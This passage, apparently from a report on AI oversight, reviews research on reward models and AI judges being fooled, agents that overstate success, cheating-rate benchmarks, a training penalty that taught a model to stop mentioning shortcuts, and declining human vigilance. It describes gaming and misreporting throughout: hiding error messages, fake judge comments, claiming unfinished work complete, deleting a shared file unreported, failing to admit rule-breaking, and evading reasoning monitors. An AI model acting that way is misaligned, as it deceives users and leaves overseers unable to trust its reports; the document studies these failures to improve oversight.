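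In another run, the critics kept the newer model and the new instructions but again cut the story for the model in training and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. So access to the story explains most of the improvement, while the newer model or the new instructions explain why accuracy stopped falling. The critics didn't test those two changes separately.

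Besides repairing faults, the new set-up gave the reward model a direct defence against made-up evidence, which many human raters don't have. Such evidence was one of the main ways the original model misled people. The new instructions described a fact checker that would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model to distrust the unverified ones.

The critique leaves a lot of the original work untouched:

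- They didn't repeat the human study, so they have no new false positive rates for people.
- They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, though it had also lacked the story.
- They didn't retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

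Cost was part of the reason. Each run with full stories needed eight A100 processors for about three days.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues answered that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They wanted to simulate people who don't have time to check a long source, and the judges in the earlier study hadn't had the full story either. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software and among companies that can't afford to process long texts. In their view, whether an experiment induces deception on purpose is a matter of degree.

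The first part of this reply has some merit, because real raters often judge a summary without reading the document. But the judges in the experiment had the passage and could look things up for three minutes, so the proxy had less information than the people it stood for. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier study had aids, including a tool for verifying quotations.

The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. A judge's hurry is a reason to withhold information from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer. The paper didn't make either choice clear. A table in its appendix omits the story from both models' inputs, so a reader would probably take the omission as shorthand.

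The critics also overstate one point, that the model could do little except learn to persuade. Correctness rose in the control that trained on true answers. If that control used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, the model had at least some room to improve, and training on the proxies did not produce that improvement.

On balance, the reading results are poor evidence of what a competent developer's training would produce. The programming result is better evidence, because its proxy copied what the judges actually did and nobody has shown that its faults matter much. Fluri has since argued more broadly, with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues in *Position* (2026), that many studies of misaligned AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

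### A theory of raters who see only part of the work

The case for worrying about ratings doesn't depend on this experiment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves that RLHF can reward deception when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. Evaluators already often have such a partial view. For example, people who use ChatGPT to search the web rate its answers without seeing most of the pages it read.

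In their model, every run of a task has a true value, *G*. The evaluator sees an incomplete record, such as a log file, and considers which runs could have produced it. Averaging *G* over those runs gives an apparent value, *H*. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats *H* as *G*. With enough ratings, training favours whatever behaviour has the highest average *H*.

The evaluator overestimates a run by *H* − *G* when that is positive, and underestimates it by *G* − *H* when that is positive. Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that training favours with the behaviour that is truly best, and define two ways it can go wrong:

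- **Deceptive inflation** means that evaluators overestimate the behaviour more, on average, than they would the best behaviour, and that its average apparent value is higher.
- **Overjustification** means that evaluators underestimate the behaviour less than they would the best behaviour, but that its average true value is lower.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification, the less familiar of the two, with the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next step.

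In a small example of deceptive inflation, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver and now tries to install a second package, an installation that succeeds half the time. The agent can leave error messages on or switch them off. If the installation fails with messages off, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the driver. Stopping there is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5. An evaluator who thinks the two equally likely values the log at −2.

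| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 11 | 11 |
| Installation fails, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Average with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

This evaluator gives higher ratings when the agent hides errors, even though showing them is better, so training on those ratings teaches the agent to hide them. A little suspicion doesn't fix this, because with these numbers, showing errors gets the higher rating only if the evaluator thinks the probability that a silent log means a hidden failure is above five in six.

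The general proof uses the fact that average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Suppose training favours a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is worse. Moving from the best behaviour to this one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference increases. This requires overestimation to rise (deceptive inflation), underestimation to fall (overjustification), or both.

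When an answer can only be right or wrong, overestimating it means accepting a wrong answer. The theory therefore concerns the same quantity that Wen and colleagues tried to measure.

Lang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving the training process information about what evaluators can't see. They used a simulated evaluator in four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen badly, and the method found the best behaviour in three of them. The exception was the installation example with the same even odds. A successful installation leaves the same log whether messages were on or off, so no number of ratings can show which setting the evaluator would prefer. The method also needs a full description of what the evaluator believes, which nobody has for a real person. A later theoretical paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), tries to make this more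 manageable by describing a belief as the strengths of a set of features.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is, and it applies only when the behaviour that looks best isn't the best. It also assumes that evaluators lack information. Evaluators who saw everything but were too hurried or inexpert to follow it would have to be modelled differently, though the result might well be similar. *RLHS* (2025) treats raters who can't foresee how advice will turn out as a separate problem.

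### Experiments since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment, including the human judges, with a stronger model. The closest work uses an AI judge instead of people.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model roughly comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition mathematics. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was right. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the trained model's accuracy. That accuracy started slightly below the judge's own, which was about 66%, and peaked at 72.6%. After that, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A version trained on the true answers peaked at 77.3%.

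This judge had the whole problem and the whole visible solution, so missing information can't explain the decline. But some of the model's tricks would probably not have worked on a person. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as though they came from the judge. The model also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Adding a critic to argue against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer.

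*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used much smaller models and primary-school arithmetic problems, but compared several judges. The table shows four of the twelve pairings of judge and trained model, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Trained model | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepted | Judge's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
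| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

In the first row, a developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have seen a perfect score for a model that got 98% of the answers wrong. The same small model stayed at about 32% correct when Wang trained it on the true answers, so training with the weak judge made it worse. The larger model gained about five points when trained on the true answers, and no judge in the study convincingly matched that gain.

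Across the twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end, though twelve pairings are too few to rule out other explanations. Better judges still made mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

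Two further studies measured misleading language instead of wrong answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only for persuading. In one setting, the model played a prosecutor trying to convince a juror to convict. It came to use more false information and misrepresentation, especially when the listener was harder to persuade. Rewarding persuasion alone is an extreme case, but it is close to what the critics think the original reading experiment did by accident.

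### When ignorance becomes an incentive

A model doesn't always learn to mislead raters who can't check its answers. It also matters whether the model has a practical way to be right more often. The approval formula from the warehouse discussion roughly shows why. On the reading task, about half the answers were correct, and before training, people accepted 41% of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). One more percentage point of correctness would then have added about 0.59 points of approval, and one more point on the false positive rate about 0.50. Being right raised approval slightly more, but a model with only a tenth of the story had little chance of being right more often. Once the false positive rate had reached 65%, another point of correctness would have added only 0.35 points.

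Kenton and colleagues' results fit this account. Their model first improved at mathematics, an improvement the judge could often recognise, and later learned tricks. A short trial might therefore show developers ratings and accuracy rising together, but without an answer key they would not know when to stop training.

Neither side of the dispute has tested the case that matters most for work people can't check, in which the model has the information it needs but its rater doesn't. Both lacked it in the original experiment, and both had it in the repaired version. Many AI systems now read far more than the people who rate them, so a model could give a right answer that its rater couldn't confirm. Lang and colleagues' theorem covers that situation and shows that the incentive to mislead can exist, but not how often training would produce misleading answers. The existing code could help measure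 this if someone gave the full story to the model, withheld it from the reward model, and then gave people three minutes each to judge the answers.

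## Agents that report more success than they achieved

Automatic tests can accept or reject a change to a computer program in seconds, while a programmer who knows the project can take longer to decide whether the change is any good. Comparing the two verdicts shows how often changes that pass the tests fail the programmer's review. The programs that misled student judges came from a small model trained on two easy tests. Researchers have since examined code from leading models, as well as larger jobs that no test covers, where the user may have little evidence except the AI's own report.

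### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This well-known benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files and running programs) proposes a change to the code, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the change passes the tests. In a real project, a maintainer must also agree to merge the change (make it part of the code).

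METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so on only one of 27 problems.

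Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose changes they would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted gap was similar under a looser standard that counted any change maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

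The maintainers also gave their main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem, some fixed it but broke something else, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Changes in the last group are still correct, so the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests passed incorrect work. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer changes that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the quality.

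METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked some of the automatic checks they usually rely on, and all five models are now old. Merge rates may have been improving more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

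Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An initial filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, with 200 judged broken. Software engineers working in groups of five put the number at 249. Some tests failed correct solutions because they checked for details that the instructions never mentioned. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers reported this second fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

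The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that were too easy. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some errors raise scores and others lower them, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a benchmark score.

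### How much faster developers thought they were

Experts can also misjudge how much an AI tool is helping them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

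These results come from the tools of early 2025 and are weak evidence of how fast developers work now. METR tried to update them, but reported in February 2026 that the same study design no longer worked well because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Among developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took about 18% less time with AI in the raw figures, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because of the missing tasks.

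The gap between what the developers believed and what the study measured is still informative, because they were specialists who could read every line of the code and they still misjudged whether they had finished sooner. A study that relied on a survey would have concluded that AI sped them up. METR later wrote that the low merge rates make the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a change that passes its tests may still need a lot of work.

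### Work that no test covers

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, described how agents behave on larger and vaguer jobs. He had been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on difficult projects, often with several agents working for long periods without supervision. He found that they skipped parts of the work, stopped early and wrote reports that implied they had finished. He calls this apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model tries to make its work look successful, possibly at the expense of actual success.

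In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation before another finishes, and to let the program be interrupted at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it never added the interruptions. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really done the conversion, it acknowledged that it hadn't.

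One agent ran a script to set up some new computers and said the job was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. Another agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to an intermediate step. The agent didn't mention this flaw when asked to show some examples, and presented a neat sample instead. It pointed out the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

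Greenblatt tried several ways to prevent early stopping. When he told Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly, it often ignored the instruction or claimed to be short of time when there was no deadline. He then gave it a checklist and allowed it to stop only after writing that it had completed every item. Sometimes it wrote this without completing them all. Having one agent plan the work and others check it mostly solved the problem, but it slowed the work down and produced bloated results. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mainly to its ability to handle longer texts.

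Opus 4.6 also cheated more in Greenblatt's projects, though he had started giving it harder tasks at about the same time. Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, had no clean automatic score and offered a shortcut close to something legitimate. For example, someone developing a cyberattack for a security test may reasonably simulate one stage while working on another, but the model sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a complete success. On some tasks of this kind, Greenblatt saw cheating in well over half of runs.

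### AI reviewers that believe the report

Greenblatt found that having a second AI check the first one's work helps. The reviewer usually gives a reasonable picture of straightforward work if he tells it not to trust the existing reports. On harder projects, reviewers were too easily persuaded and sometimes accepted claimed achievements that weren't real. In a few cases, they did so even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred, and they missed much more when he hadn't. Reviews were also often less critical when the working agent wrote its own reviewer's instructions.

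When agents overstate their results, choosing between attempts by a reviewer's score can be worse than choosing at random. Greenblatt reports that runs which cheat and overstate their results tend to accomplish less but look better, so the score may have little connection with real progress. Suppose a developer runs the same project ten times and keeps the version the reviewer scores highest. If one run has cheated convincingly, the developer will probably keep that one, and running the project a hundred times would only make it more likely that at least one run does so.

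Greenblatt once had several agents work separately on improving a numerical score, then asked another agent to combine their methods and explain the differences. One method's high score came from cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the agent's summary, but the summary didn't flag the problem, and Greenblatt wasted time having the agent combine and adjust the methods. When he asked, the agent immediately confirmed the cheating.

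Greenblatt estimates that reviewers and prompts tailored to particular faults removed about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, but setting them up required his judgement. He also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if the agents working on it had been using regular reviews to decide what to do next. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, an AI judge became unreliable as a model was trained against its verdicts. Greenblatt's reviewers may have had a milder version of this problem, because the agents revised their work in response to reviews but were not trained further.

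### What might cause it

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade work during reinforcement learning when success is hard to check. For example, a model might be writing a report with one difficult part. It can attempt that part and risk a visible failure, or leave it out and write as though the report were complete. Suppose a failed attempt and a detected omission get the same low mark, while a successful attempt and an undetected omission get the same high mark. Attempting the difficult part then earns a higher mark on average only if the chance of success is greater than the chance that the grader misses the omission. With a 40% chance of success and a 70% chance that the grader misses the omission, training favours leaving the part out.

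This would explain why Greenblatt saw the most trouble on tasks that were both very hard and hard to check. Agents are less likely to succeed at harder tasks, and a weaker grader is more likely to miss what they leave out. It would also explain why better models might still have the problem, because people give them harder tasks.

He doesn't think the models plan to deceive anyone. His best guess is that they have learned habits that scored well in training, helped along by something like motivated reasoning. He sees a separate problem with conceptual and written work, where the models seemed to him to barely try.

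Lack of ability could explain some of this behaviour. A model might leave out part of a task because it has lost track of it, and Greenblatt says he often can't tell which explanation is right. The best evidence that lack of ability isn't the whole explanation is that the models could often identify a flaw as soon as he asked about it. But asking about flaws also hints that there may be some, and he notes that models asked to look for issues sometimes assume there must be one. A model's admission that a script failed, when the errors were on the screen, is therefore stronger evidence than its ability to spot a flawed question on request.

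The evidence is also narrow. It comes mainly from one researcher's experience with two models from one company, and he gives examples and impressions more often than counts. He acknowledges that the way he works makes the problems more common and more visible, and he expects far fewer of them when someone works closely with an AI on ordinary programming. He says other people, especially outside AI companies, have described similar experiences to him, but nobody collected those reports systematically.

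An employee of an AI company made a different objection in the comments, that Greenblatt had left out the good news. The employee accepted the examples as a reason to think the behaviour more common than he or she had believed. But a few years earlier, the employee said, researchers thought that models this capable might secretly pursue their own goals, deliberately undermine their overseers or work to cover up their mistakes. The models seemed not to be doing this, and would generally admit a mistake when asked. The employee added that faults that come from learned habits are easier to find and measure than deliberate deception. Greenblatt largely agreed, although he was less sure that models never cover up mistakes, and he had never expected scheming to be likely at this level of ability.

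Whether an agent omits a failed step out of habit or on purpose matters less to a user who wants to know if the work is right than to someone worried about an AI takeover. The report has the same gap either way. If the agent omitted the step out of habit, though, a direct question will probably reveal it, provided the user thinks to ask.

Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that by April 2027 the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about 45% that they would be almost completely gone. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar problems were very likely to continue in work where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the job. He is concerned mainly because AI safety research includes a lot of such work.

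### Rates of cheating and omission in late 2026

Newer measurements cover many more models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

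The table gives the results for nine of the 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
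| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the order of the best models means little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

These figures fit the optimistic half of Greenblatt's forecast, since the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom cheat in ways that Gray Swan can recognise. They don't test the other half. A poor choice of method in a research project is much harder to score than the deletion of another team's file, which the writer of the shared-files scenario knew was wrong.

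In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported how often AI models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, either by going outside the permitted scope or by breaking an explicit rule. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute used another AI model to read each run and flag cheating. It treats the results as minimum figures because that model may have missed some cases.

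When the institute questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. This conflicts with Greenblatt's experience of models that confess when asked, but the models and tasks were different, and an agent that has broken an explicit rule may answer differently from one that has left work unfinished. Asking an agent directly is therefore not a reliable way to learn what it did.

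A model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had low cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, and when OpenAI released them in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

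The 0.8% also calls for caution because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get too favourable a score. OpenAI's system card, which describes the two models' safety tests, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when someone was evaluating it, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Nobody has shown that a model behaved better because it recognised a test in Gray Swan's scenarios.

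### A penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it to look for cheating. Google reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during one training run. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

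Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted shortcuts from the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the other change. The worked example of two model versions also had fewer noticed errors and more undetected ones, but in this episode a real developer measured both. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

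Training made a certain kind of sentence less likely but didn't always remove the shortcuts, so the model needn't have intended to hide anything. The same could happen to the reports that agents write for users. If raters mark down a report that admits to a skipped step, training might produce fewer skipped steps or fewer admissions. Google's result shows that training can produce fewer admissions, but it comes from a single training run, and a penalty on reports written for users might work differently.

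### Whether commercial pressure will fix it

AI companies lose money if their agents do bad work, so they may solve this problem without outside pressure. Customers complain about unfinished tasks and can switch to a competitor. The companies also use agents for their own research, where an exaggerated result wastes time and computing power. Some evidence suggests that these incentives work. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay wrote that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay, was already better at completing whole tasks. The commenter had also heard from a supplier of training tasks that Anthropic had introduced rules against some of these behaviours at least a month before the essay.

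Complaints, however, come only from customers who notice an error. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users noticed and reported in public posts. An AI model sorted the reports, and nobody verified them. About 17% involved destructive actions, such as deleting files, while only 2.4% involved an agent faking a measurement and 1.2% involved tampering with tests. Agents may destroy things seven times as often as they fake measurements, or people may notice a missing folder within minutes but never find out about most fake measurements. Neither the collection nor a company's customer complaints can distinguish between these explanations.

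Complaints can also fall because errors have become harder to see, as in the worked example. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. If staff release whichever version of an agent customers complain about least, they may pick the one with the most persuasive reports.

Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought the market would still reduce hidden faults somewhat, because people who switched to a better agent would find its apps more pleasant to use and easier to change, even if they couldn't say what had improved. That seems right for software that people use every day, because they notice the combined effect of small faults and can compare one agent's work with another's. It applies less well to a warehouse analysis, which the manager commissions once and can't compare with what a better agent would have written.

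Companies might fix the problem for work that customers can check, but Greenblatt expects the benefit for work that is harder to check to depend on how they do it. He expects little benefit if they collect good grades for research tasks that are fairly easy to verify, or make agents extremely good at raising measurable scores. He expects methods that train a general habit of doing the job properly to help much more. He thinks commercial incentives might help a lot without solving the problem, but he isn't confident about this.

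Gray Swan's results could come from models that have learned to do honest work in general, or from models that have learned to avoid recognisable cheating. No measurements so far show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers could give long research projects to models with very different cheating rates, then have experts spend days establishing what each agent achieved and compare that with its report. If the models that cheat least also wrote the most accurate reports, that would be good evidence that the improvement carries over, at least to work that experts can judge in a few days.

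Outside tests can also cause more kinds of faults to hurt sales. Before Gray Swan published its figures, a company choosing between two agents could not easily have known that one cheated more than ten times as often as the other. Now the worse agent's maker has a reason to improve it. But Gray Swan could test for a deleted file because it knew the file should still be there. A similar test of warehouse analyses would need someone who could tell which ones counted the savings twice.

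## Why people check less as AI gets better

A programmer using a coding agent has to catch mistakes either while the agent is working or in the result. How closely programmers watch depends partly on how much they trust the agent. Anthropic has published data on how programmers' supervision changes with experience.

### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. They can also interrupt it while it works.

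People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

The longest turns also got longer. In autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed along with better models.

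Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, new users seldom interrupt because the approval prompts already give them a chance to object.

The same fact also supports a more pessimistic reading. Stopping a bad command counts as an interruption when an experienced user does it with auto-approval on, but not when a new user refuses the command at the prompt. Some of the rise from 5% to 9% may therefore be corrections that users once made by refusing commands, while other corrections may no longer happen. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. When Claude classified 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone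 else, they correct Claude or give it missing technical context in about 3 turns out of 100.

There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings lead beginners to approve each step. The auto-approval figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. The beginners' figures also don't prove that beginners check carefully, since a person can click "approve" without reading.

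A second dataset, from software that other companies build on Claude, suggests that people are less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Researchers would need to know how many serious mistakes the agent made, and what share of them users stopped in time by refusing permission or interrupting, to tell the two readings apart. An interruption rate of 9% isn't enough, because it could come from users who catch nearly every mistake or from users who miss most of them. Researchers could have experts review a random sample of sessions and compare beginners with experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty. If both groups stopped the same share of mistakes, experienced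 users would be supervising differently but no less effectively. A trial that assigned auto-approval at random would be even better, because it would separate the effect of the setting from the kind of person who chooses it.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. It causes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow advice that is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises some of the medical evidence. A 2012 review found that users of clinical software can accept its recommendations too readily and miss errors the software introduces. In a 2023 study, wrong AI output led radiologists to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

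Better AI can make people less careful. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* discusses an experiment by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Those with the worse AI were more alert and critical, and their own skills improved.

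Other experts make nearly the opposite mistake. The Wharton School's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI tool alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists. But those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't, because they gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, even though these were often based on the same information the radiologists had.

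These findings are easier to reconcile if effort and trust are separate, so that someone can check less carefully without trusting the AI much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found both effects: people tried less hard when the AI was confident, but they still gave its predictions too little weight. The paper concluded that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the uncertain cases. That policy would work badly for an AI that is confidently wrong, as the models trained on human ratings often were.

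### The price of looking for rare errors

People may also check less because checking is no longer worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors, argue that rarer errors make vigilance more expensive for an employer. A reviewer whose AI seldom fails spends nearly all day confirming good work, and the employer can't see how carefully the reviewer checks. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises.

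Suppose a reviewer values the effort of each check at $1, a check always reveals any error, and the employer pays only for errors caught. If one output in ten is wrong, the reviewer catches an error in one check out of ten on average, so the reward for each error must be at least $10 to cover the effort. If one in a thousand is wrong, the reward must be at least $1,000.

The reward is a hundred times larger, but the employer still pays the same total on average. A reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs will on average collect $10 a hundred times in the first case and $1,000 once in the second. Both come to $1,000, or $1 per output. The paradox arises only if the employer has to pay for something else.

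*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a more general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The employer pays a reward *R* for each correct output and nothing extra for catching errors. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, and suppose again that checking an output takes $1 worth of effort. A reviewer who passes everything on unread expects to earn (1 − *p*)*R* per output, while one who checks everything earns *R* − 1 after subtracting the effort. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if *pR* is at least 1, so the minimum rewards are again $10 and $1,000. But the employer now pays the reward on every output, because they are all correct after checking.

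| AI's error rate | Smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile | Cost per output if the employer pays for caught errors | Cost per output if the employer pays for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

Paying reviewers for the errors they catch therefore looks much better, but someone must confirm that each reported error is real, or reviewers will start reporting errors in good work. A reviewer might also go weeks without a reward, and most people would want extra pay to accept that. Fines could work too, since a careful reviewer would never have to pay the $1,000 for letting an error through. Yin and colleagues rule out negative payments, which is reasonable for ordinary employees, although the fear of losing a job or a professional licence can have a similar effect.

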